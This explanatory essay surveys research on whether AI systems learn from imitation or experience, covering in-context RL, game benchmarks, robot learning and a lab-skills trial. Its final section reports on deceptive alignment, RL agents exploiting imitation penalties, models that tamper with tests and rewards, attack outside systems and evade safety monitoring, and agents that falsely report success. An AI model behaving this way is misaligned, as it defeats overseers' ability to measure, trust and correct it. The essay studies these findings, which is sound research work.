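In a task called Dark Room, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. It then starts again from the centre, with the goal in the same place. Given a new goal, the trained transformer improved from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights, and it needed fewer attempts than the agents it had copied. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) describes how developers can encourage this faster learning by training on only one in every few recorded episodes, which makes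 the improvement from each episode to the next larger.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* suggests that the model may have learned only a narrow strategy. The Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so a model can wander until it earns a reward and then return to that spot every time. The goal is never more than eight steps from the centre. A model that had learned only this strategy would appear to be learning, but it would fail at any other kind of task.

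The trick doesn't explain another experiment, in which the model chose repeatedly among ten slot machines. In training, the odd-numbered machines nearly always paid best. In the test, the even-numbered ones did, and the model still found them. It had copied a way of learning, though a very simple one that needs little more than a running record of what each machine has paid.

More complicated learning methods seem harder for transformers to imitate. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) found that as the interaction got longer, the imitation error grew by 0.010 for UCB, which relies on running totals, and by 0.051 for Q-learning, which builds each estimate on earlier estimates. This fits Byrnes's argument about long chains of updates, although the experiment didn't identify what the networks were doing internally. Transformers can perform a single update, however. In *Transformers Provably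 Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) proved that a simplified transformer block can carry out standard RL updates, and trained models that did so on small random problems.

Long histories also take up a lot of memory. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) had a second network compress old experience into a fixed number of summaries. Their model eventually performed as well as ordinary algorithm distillation, with much shorter inputs. This saves memory, but matching the ordinary method doesn't show that the model can learn anything more advanced.

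Byrnes thinks this line of research confuses learning a solution with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat the boss in a video game may then win on the second try, but only because they now know the boss's weak point. He suggests ending the recordings before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the model trained on them goes on to beat the best play it saw, as the teacher would have with more training. He hasn't found a paper in which this happens.

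### Games that come without instructions

Current language models have trained on far more than the histories of a few small agents, including many accounts of people finding things out. Researchers test how well these models learn from their own experience by giving them games whose rules they must discover.

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a grid. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who completed the same level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released it in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.50%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra had reached 62.7% by September.

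Both scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that runs a model and determines what input it gets at each turn. This harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps the notes a model writes, but not the rest of the model's reasoning. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's score and Astra's 62.7%, since both used the standard harness.

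OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

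These results support the reader who defended notes, because models with fixed weights did much better when they could keep what they had worked out. Astra invented a shorthand for objects, rules and plans. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

However, ARC Prize builds the games from basic concepts and gives them fixed, predictable rules, so a model can succeed by combining ideas it already has. Byrnes similarly argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code could, without learning anything new, do programming tasks that take people eight hours. Outsiders also can't tell how much of Astra's skill came from text and how much from RL. The scores show that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a small world quickly, but they are weak evidence about whether it could build up a new field.

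*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) made it harder for models to rely on what they already knew by using 20 new text games with strange hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. An agent played each game five or ten times in a row, and a score of 100 was the best result known or estimated to be possible.

A record of earlier games clearly helped both models improve with experience. Without it, Claude Opus 5 scored 5.1 points lower in its last few games than in its first few, but with the full record in its input, it scored 11.4 points higher. Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points without the record and 16.9 with it. A harness that let the agent decide when to look back or run calculations helped more. The best agent, Opus 5 running in Claude Code, reached an average peak score of 81.8.

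Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game, and their average peak was 43.6. Counting only the best student in each game, the average was 84.3, so Li and colleagues conclude that top human players still lead. That comparison favours people, because it compares the best of at least 21 students with an agent's average over three trials. However, only the agents could write and run programs.

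In half of the games, the characters or objects changed between rounds while the rules stayed the same. Opus 5 gained 3.5 points per round in these games, almost as much as the 4.1 it gained when nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 2.2, compared with 4.9 when nothing changed. Some of the weaker agents had remembered which choice worked, such as a position on a menu, without working out why.

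### When experience misleads

A learner also has to notice when an old lesson no longer applies. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested this with simple calendar, task and mail services. An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting. Before a second, similar task, the service sometimes changed without announcing it. For example, it might rename the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests", then accept requests in the old form while ignoring the names in them. Six models took part, and their success on the second task depended heavily on their experience:

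| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Agents with out-of-date experience did much worse than beginners, even when they could find the current instructions with one search. Nearly all the agents that failed reported success. The success rate was 46% after one earlier task and 26% after ten. Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped, but telling them to check the stored result raised the success rate to 91% with complete documentation.

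Fixed weights don't explain all of this. The service gave no sign that anything was wrong, so even an agent whose weights keep changing, as Sutton wants, would have had to check to learn of the problem. The agents also seem to treat their own history as a demonstration to copy. When Xu and colleagues replaced the first task with a hand-written record in which the agent checked its result, 84% of agents then checked theirs, compared with 30% when they had done the first task themselves. However, one of the six models checked every time and nearly always recovered.

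Agents can also learn too much from bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a model read about a run in which an agent used the more reliable of two tools and the tool failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh copy of the model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, which covered at least 180 runs of each, and chose which tool to use next. If the better tool had worked in 270 of 300 runs, one more failure would lower its success rate only from 90% to 89.7%, still far above the other tool's 50% to 70%.

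Across 11 models and 256 invented tasks, the copies chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading such a lesson and 0.4% of the time after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was about four times larger when the record included no statement that failures were independent, and in those cases a recent failure might reasonably suggest a fault. For five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, any effect was under 10 percentage points. Telling the writer it could recommend no change, and using the same instructions after success and failure, cut the rate of worse choices to 3.1%, so much of the problem came from asking a model to find a lesson in every failure.

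This matters for the defence of notes, because a model that relies on notes has to write good ones. In one of the Learn2Play games, a system rewrote an agent's instructions after each round. After a single combination of gems failed, it banned many others, including one that would have worked. Keeping the full record is safer, since the agent can go back to the evidence, but a record of years of work would be far too long to read at every step.

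### Changing the weights during use

Developers could avoid that problem by putting what a model learns into its weights. One cheap way is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, it contains nearly 17 million numbers. $B$ and $A$ can be thin tables, 8 numbers wide, with only 65,536 numbers together. Training normally finds the numbers in $B$ and $A$ through many small steps. Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2026, trains a second network to produce them directly from a document. The model can then use the document's contents without having the document in its input.

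A reader offered this as evidence against Byrnes, who replied that it isn't what he means by continual learning, which is learning that can grow from nothing to expertise, with each new idea building on earlier ones. Storing a document falls well short of that. Another reader suggested much larger corrections, perhaps as large as the model itself. Others proposed having a model learn from its input first, then training the next version on what worked. Such methods would still have to deal with forgetting, which Sutton admitted is a problem in his own field.

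Byrnes doesn't rule out that some method of this kind will succeed, and he expects somebody to invent real continual learning sooner or later. But he wouldn't count it as imitation, because the learning would come from the program that gathers data and changes the weights, and the model wouldn't have learned that program by predicting what people write. His claim therefore allows for a model that gets its first abilities from text and then learns from experience by another method, which is close to what Javed wants.

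Byrnes goes further and predicts that language models left to themselves will never invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. One reader cited a recent mathematical system as a reason to doubt this. Byrnes replied that the system relied on the proof checker Lean, whereas people made progress in mathematics long before proof checkers existed.

Researchers could settle the argument about notes by running the linear algebra experiment. They would have to filter the subject out of a capable model's training data, along with the large parts of physics and statistics that use it. To check that the model could learn the subject at all, they would train one copy's weights on the textbooks and test it on questions the books don't answer. If it passed, they would use RL to train other copies to take notes on other unfamiliar subjects, then give them the linear algebra textbooks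 only as input, with no time limit for writing notes. If those copies did as well as the retrained one, fixed weights would be less of a barrier than Byrnes thinks. If they failed however long they worked, he would be right that this kind of understanding has to go into the weights.

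## Physical skill and laboratory work

A textbook can contain everything a student needs to know about linear algebra, but nobody has written down how hard to pull on each kind of cloth while folding it. Robotics is therefore a severe test of the claim that machines can learn what they need from human data. Laboratory work is another, and beginners have tried to learn it from the internet and from language models.

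### Why text and video leave so much out

A video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses or what commands its muscles receive. When someone presses on a firm surface, the surface gives way by

$$x = \frac{F}{k}$$

where $F$ is the force and $k$ the stiffness. If the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, a light touch of 5 newtons moves the surface 0.1 millimetres, and a hard push of 50 newtons moves it 1 millimetre. The two look nearly the same on video, though one might break what is underneath.

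In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies will fail to teach humanoid robots dexterity by training them on videos of people. He points out that human dexterity depends on dense touch sensors in the fingertips. Robotics & Automation News (2025) quotes him as saying that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data".

A robot's mistakes also change its task. If it picks up a shirt by the wrong edge, it then has to handle a crumpled shirt, which its demonstrators may never have done. Its errors can therefore accumulate, like those of a driving system trained to imitate human drivers.

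Robots also have far less data to learn from than language models do. Goldberg (2025) puts the gap at 100,000 years in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. According to the abstract of his talk at NYU, the figure comes from converting a large model's training words and images into years. A rough check gives a similar number. At three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need about 90,000 years to read the 15.1 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's main pretraining stage. Nobody has a comparable stock of recorded movements, because people post their writing online but not recordings of their hand movements.

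### Learning from demonstrations

Most developers now start with a model already trained on web text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots. The result, called a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written command into movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to Google's RT-2 in July 2023. Web data help the model recognise a coffee cup and understand a request for espresso, and the recordings teach it how to move.

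People usually make these recordings by teleoperation, steering the robot remotely. The robot's own body can carry out the recorded commands, which solves one of the problems with video. But teleoperation is slow and expensive.

For the Chinese company Xiaomi (2026), people carried hand-held grippers with cameras through more than 1,700 homes, shops, factories and other places, and recorded 100,000 hours of work without a robot. Xiaomi then added over 7,200 hours of its own recordings from robots in homes, along with other data. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that success in unfamiliar places rose from about 25% to 75% as training data increased. Making the model larger helped much less.

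The same pretraining also helped the model learn new tasks from fewer demonstrations. With fewer than 10 hours of demonstrations per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time on four tasks such as packing boxes and loading laundry, according to ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). π0.5, an older model from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 40% of the time. With up to 40 hours, the figures were 85% and 53%. Xiaomi ran these comparisons itself, and every score for a single task is a multiple of ten, which suggests only about ten trials each. Its model's score on refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60% with more demonstrations, a difference of perhaps one trial.

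Other companies report the same trend. Generalist, an American company, trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of physical data and says that each of its headline results needed only about one more hour of robot data. Most of this evidence comes from companies with a product to sell, and it is recent. In 2024, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* still described robotics as lacking comprehensive scaling laws.

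Even so, half a million hours is only 57 years of continuous recording. Goldberg expects robots doing paid work to supply much of the remaining data, once conventional engineering has made them useful enough to deploy. In a small example from Physical Intelligence, adding data from Weave, a company that makes laundry robots, to a model's pretraining cut its missed grasps per load by 42% and the number of times a person had to step in by 50%.

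### What a robot learns from its own attempts

A robot that only copies teleoperators also copies their hesitations, and it may fail in ways they never did. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence added practice. The underlying model combines a language model of 4 billion weights with a smaller network that produces movements, and it first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each new task, it then trained on demonstrations of that task and went through one or more rounds of practice:

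1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an expert takes over remotely to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns from all the attempts so far to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish.
3. A program uses these predictions to label every action as good or bad. It always labels the expert's corrections as good.
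4. The model trains on all the data again, bad actions included, with each action's label in its input.

During use, the input always carries the "good" label, so the model produces the kind of action that was paired with that label in training. This lets the model learn from failed attempts without copying them.

The label in step 3 depends on the action's advantage:

$$A = V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t) - N$$

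Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$, and $V$ is minus the predicted time left. Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 60 seconds. If the prediction falls to 50 after the robot works for 5 seconds, the robot has gained time and $A$ is $-50 + 60 - 5 = 5$. If the robot drops a sleeve in those 5 seconds and the prediction rises to 70, $A$ is $-15$. An action counts as good if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task. This is close to Sutton's temporal-difference learning.

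The tasks were folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes for a factory and making double espressos on a commercial machine. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and on the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

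In each round of box assembly, the robot made 600 attempts unaided and 360 with corrections. Its rate of successes fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. Two other tests used no corrections. In one, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised its successes per hour by half. In the other, it folded a shirt that was laid flat in a position chosen because the robot, when trained only on demonstrations, often left the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. It had no new demonstrations, so this improvement came from its own experience.

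Physical Intelligence measured all of this itself, and its human raters judged which attempts succeeded. The main comparisons also leave out a model trained on an equal number of additional demonstrations, which might have improved too. But how the model used its experience clearly mattered, because two other learning methods, given the same practice data on T-shirts and shorts, barely improved on the demonstration-trained model.

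The robot still needed people to label results, correct mistakes and reset the scene after each attempt. It explored little, mostly trying variations on what it already did. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because imitation had already given it sensible movements. Like a language model, the robot needed a starting point before it could learn from practice.

By April 2026 Physical Intelligence had a single model, π0.7, that it said matched the separate π\*0.6 specialists on these tasks. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data included failed and slow attempts, with notes on their quality and speed. The model also folded T-shirts with an industrial robot for which it had no folding data, succeeding 80% of the time. Experienced teleoperators using that robot for the first time did about as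 well.

Instructions also helped once the robot had learned the necessary movements. When asked to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% with step-by-step instructions, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The Decoder questions how new the task was, because the training data included another robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. No outside team has confirmed the results, according to Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises*. If they hold up, instructions can help a robot use its existing abilities in the right order, as they did for GPT-4 in Crafter.

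### Practice in simulation and learning from video

Practice on a physical robot is slow, breaks things and needs someone to tidy up. A simulated robot can practise thousands of times in parallel, but this helps only if the simulator gets the relevant physics right. Walking suits this method well because it depends largely on a few quantities, such as mass, friction and motor strength. Developers can vary these in training so that the robot learns to cope with whichever values it meets in the real world.

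Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs. The policy then controlled real robots without further training, including some whose joints the team had restricted. Training on enough different bodies evidently allows a policy to adapt to a new one.

Crumpled cloth and sticky cardboard are much harder to simulate. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the researcher Kyle Vedder still expects robotics to follow the same path as language models, with imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. He thinks the main remaining problem is building those simulations from real scenes.

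A model can also learn from video to predict how a scene will change, and use the predictions to choose movements. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained such a model, called a world model, on more than a million hours of first-person video of people, and that the model then needed only hours of fine-tuning on a robot. These claims come from a press release, and nobody outside the company has checked them. Physical Intelligence also reports that its models become able to apply what they learn from human video to robots as the models get larger.

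These results weaken Brooks's argument without refuting it. The robot that practised making espresso had three cameras and readings of its joint and gripper positions, but no touch sensors, so such tasks require less sense of touch than one might think. But it used two simple grippers, and Brooks's argument concerns hands as dexterous as a person's, which none of these systems has.

### What beginners learned in a laboratory

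The same question arises when the learner is a person and the model only gives advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks taken from virology research over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet, including videos, and the other half could also use the best language models of the time.

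Language models had been doing very well on written tests of laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

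Too few people finished for this comparison to show much either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than a doubling.

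There were other signs of a modest benefit. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. They succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and took about six days less. Yet people who used the models more did no better at this task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some techniques better than written advice.

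That is plausible, but lack of manual skill wasn't the only obstacle. In one task the models often gave wrong technical answers that a beginner couldn't recognize as wrong. This bad advice caused failures that better models may prevent. Because all the models date from mid-2025, the trial can't show how much a current model would help.

The internet-only group's success may be the more surprising result. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of this group managed it without one. Unlike the physicists who failed to build a laser from written sources alone, these beginners could watch the technique on video. They also had unlimited attempts, so they could find out through practice what they were doing wrong. The trial therefore measures what a language model adds to videos and practice, not what someone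 could learn by reading.

### Whether automated laboratories make hand skills unnecessary

A machine may not need a technician's skill if engineers can redesign the work to suit the machine. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley where robots make and analyse inorganic powders. They initially reported that it had produced 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Most of the successful recipes came from models trained on published papers, and the others from a program that learned from failed attempts. Other chemists disputed whether the materials were new, but they mainly blamed the software's interpretation of X-ray measurements rather than the robots' handling of the powders.

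In such a laboratory, engineers have replaced hand skill with equipment, but only for procedures they planned for. A technician can also free a stuck lid or notice that a sample looks odd. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, describes tests of an AI scientist that chooses its own experiments for up to 24 hours. The instruments are simulated, partly to avoid the difficulty of connecting the AI to real ones, so the tests measure how well it searches for a theory, not whether it could run a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once language models can direct automated equipment.

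### What nobody recorded and what only practice can supply

Much of the knowledge missing from text was missing only because nobody had recorded it. For example, models could learn how a hand moves through a kitchen once people recorded those movements with handheld grippers fitted with sensors. The same may be true of force, since a glove with pressure sensors could record what video leaves out.

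The rest depends on the learner's own body. A recording made beforehand can't capture the looseness in a particular robot's joints or the mistakes a particular model tends to make. The robot that misplaced the collar had to act before anyone could know what it needed to learn. This part seems small for simple tasks, if an hour of robot data is enough after half a million hours of other people's movements. But many developers still fine-tune for each use, and in October 2026 Physical Intelligence offered outside companies a service for doing so with their own data (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

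An experiment with three copies of one pretrained model, on identical robots with touch sensors, could measure how much of the missing knowledge is only unrecorded and how much a robot must learn from its own body. The first copy would get extra demonstrations with video and positions only, the second would get the same demonstrations with force and touch included, and the third would practise for the same number of hours. Outside testers would then give all three the same unfamiliar objects. If the second copy did as well as the third, the knowledge was missing only because force and touch had not been recorded. If the third stayed ahead however many demonstrations the second received, the robot needed to learn from its own body.

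## What the source of an ability means for safety

A robot that learns to fold shirts by practising can find methods nobody showed it. If its reward is flawed, it can also learn unwanted behaviour that earns the reward. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore care where a system's abilities come from. A system that copies people will probably keep to the kinds of things people do, while one trained on outcomes may use any method that earns a reward.

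### Why a good imitator may be safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one.

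The claim is only about extinction. People lie, steal and start wars, so a machine that copied them faithfully could still do a great deal of harm.

One of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer comes from the AI researcher David Krueger, who suggested in 2019 that "achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might infer that the people in its data were pursuing X in the best possible way, and then pursue X that way itself. The best way to make sure of achieving almost anything could be to take control of everything first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all of its data, most of which shows people acting in ordinary human ways. A model that added a few special situations in which people act optimally would be more complicated. It would also be wrong, because nobody in the data ever took control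 of everything to make sure of achieving a goal.

The chess models trained on weak players' games slightly support this reply. Winning is a simpler goal than playing like someone rated below 1000, yet those models gave weak moves a good share of the probability. But perfect chess was far beyond such small networks, so this result barely tests whether a model capable of it would still imitate weak players.

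Another objection adapts an argument that Evan Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019 about reinforcement learning. Part of the network might develop its own goal and realise that training changes the weights whenever the output is wrong. To survive and pursue its goal later, it would then imitate people well until training ended. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that an imitator would contain a part that schemes. First, the part's only job is to help with a prediction, so it doesn't need to model a world that continues after the prediction is made. Second, it would struggle to protect itself from changes during training. Another part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and the schemer merely approves that answer every time during training. A component that always outputs "yes" would do this equally well, so training should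 gradually turn the schemer's weights to something more useful. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the second reason depends on how the network is built. The first seems weaker for language models, because their training text includes a lot about how developers train language models.

They conclude that regulators can treat imitators more leniently than agents trained to plan over the long term. Today's leading models don't fit either category, because they start as imitators and are then trained with reinforcement learning.

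### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalizing a model for drifting from human behavior during RL may not preserve the safety of imitation, even though this penalty kept the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus close to human conventions.

The trouble is that the penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the people it imitates. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take. Suppose it gives such an action a probability $q$. An agent that always takes the action pays a penalty of

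$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log\frac{1}{q}$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, the penalty is 6.9. It would be infinite if it were measured against the people themselves, who never take the action. The agent may also be penalized only once, because an imitator continues patterns and may assign quite a high probability to similar actions after the first odd one.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal imitator that considers every computer program and favours short ones. When something unprecedented happens, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a small total penalty, however well the people in the data behaved. The penalty depends mainly on how short a description of the reward and the event can be. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extremely slowly.

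Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 for a whole conversation. With the cap at 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program counted each empty reply as neutral, worth half a point. Empty messages are short, so the agent could fit many of them into one conversation and collect many half points. It diverged from Mixtral mostly at the start, to establish the silence, and hardly at all afterwards.

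A cap of 10 roughly limits the agent to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Even under that cap, the agent was often silent, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that one real teacher in 22,000 would keep giving a student empty replies. Making the conversations longer under the same cap didn't make silence any rarer. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral above the agent with the larger cap 89% of the time.

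The experiment suggests that RL can seek out behaviour an imitator would rarely show by itself, although a silent teacher is not a catastrophe and Mixtral is far from the ideal imitator in the proof. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the data assigns it. If three accounts give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and no finite allowance lets the agent take it. When the accounts disagree too much, the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build this efficiently, and the same caution could stop an agent from going far beyond human ability.

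### Whether safe imitation can go far enough

Byrnes doubts that a model can copy people's ability to keep learning over years, but he grants that models that imitate people are fairly safe. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he writes that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they copy mostly aren't. He thinks this helps only a little because imitation won't produce artificial superintelligence (ASI).

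Byrnes starts from the fact that impressive achievements don't happen by chance. If an AI builds an innovative company or founds a new science, either it has copied skilled people or it has searched for actions that lead to an outcome it wants. He expects the search to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent that. For example, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". He therefore expects ruthless AI whether language models remain imitators and something else overtakes them, or somebody makes them search this way too.

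Readers objected that there are other possibilities. People learn from consequences all their lives, and most don't become ruthless, because they also have social instincts. A model that begins by imitating people might have something similar and interpret new experience in light of its existing values. Developers could also keep training its character while it learns.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, hoping they will develop new sciences. He thinks the choice of which ideas to keep would have to depend on their results, and that after centuries of this, little of the models' human starting point would remain. He also thinks training a model's character wouldn't preserve that starting point. Such training works because, in human writing, a promise to be honest usually comes before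 honest behaviour, and it becomes less reliable as the model's weights move away from those learned from human writing.

Nobody can run that experiment, but RL on today's models can show how well human-like behaviour survives on a smaller scale.

### What models do when cheating pays

Models that learn reward hacking, such as tampering with the tests that a program is supposed to pass, can go on to misbehave on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report some of the same effect outside a company's own training tasks.

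In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues, including MacDiarmid and Hubinger, published a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real training tasks that they knew were open to cheating, then put it through simulated security tests. The model attacked outside systems that it had described as real to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

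These results offer some support to both sides. The model appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader, or no chance to gain reward by misbehaving. Its human-like conduct had survived a lot of RL, as the readers who disagreed with Byrnes would expect, but the model abandoned it when there was reward to gain. Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model sought reward beyond the current task, which is evidence against the long-range scheming that Hubinger had warned about. But they also found it very hard to detect the model's problems with ordinary behavioural tests.

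They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent security incidents involving AI agents. Since they chose tasks with known flaws, the experiment doesn't show that RL on sound tasks would have the same effect. They add that eliminating flaws from very large amounts of RL is hard, and will likely get harder as models improve.

Cheating also makes it difficult to find out what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model exploited a bug or broke the task's rules:

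| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR's usual method put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it believes the wording of instructions can affect the rate. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI, in its documentation, also acknowledges instances of cheating.

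These results don't show where the habit of cheating came from. People write about cheating, so a model could have picked up some of it from text. The before-and-after comparison by Qi and colleagues is better evidence that RL caused it.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had avoided training the model to make its written reasoning look good. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it.

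### Whether rewards can correct themselves

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience increases some risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. They also expect safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour upsets people and change it, whereas a system that had stopped learning would continue.

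"Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests that the reward could also change. Its proposed health assistant, for example, would be rewarded for a mixture of measurements that depends on the user's satisfaction. The paper applies the same idea to the well-known story of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because someone told it to make them. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the goal long before that happened. The paper compares this to how people revise the targets they set each other when someone games them, and adds that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

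Byrnes had already criticised this plan in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An assistant rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction could earn more by pressuring the user to report being satisfied. He argues that adjusting the mixture doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough. He accepts that developers can usually switch off a misbehaving agent and fix its reward, but expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

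The evidence from 2026 is a problem for Silver and Sutton, because people can use feedback to correct only what they notice. The model that attacked outside systems behaved well when no grader was in view, so users would have had little reason to complain. Correction by trial and error also works best when mistakes can be undone, as when a driver swerves slightly. But people caught much of the cheating in 2025 and 2026, and none of these models was capable enough to stop its developers from retraining it. The evidence therefore doesn't confirm Byrnes's prediction about agents that plan to avoid correction.

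Byrnes was too optimistic on a smaller point. In April 2025 he expected AI companies to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model "in the very near future", because training can penalise lying and cheating just as it rewards right answers. Fourteen months later METR found the highest rate of cheating it had yet detected in a public model. Developers can penalise only the cheating they detect, and if they miss some, the penalty may teach a model to cheat less visibly.

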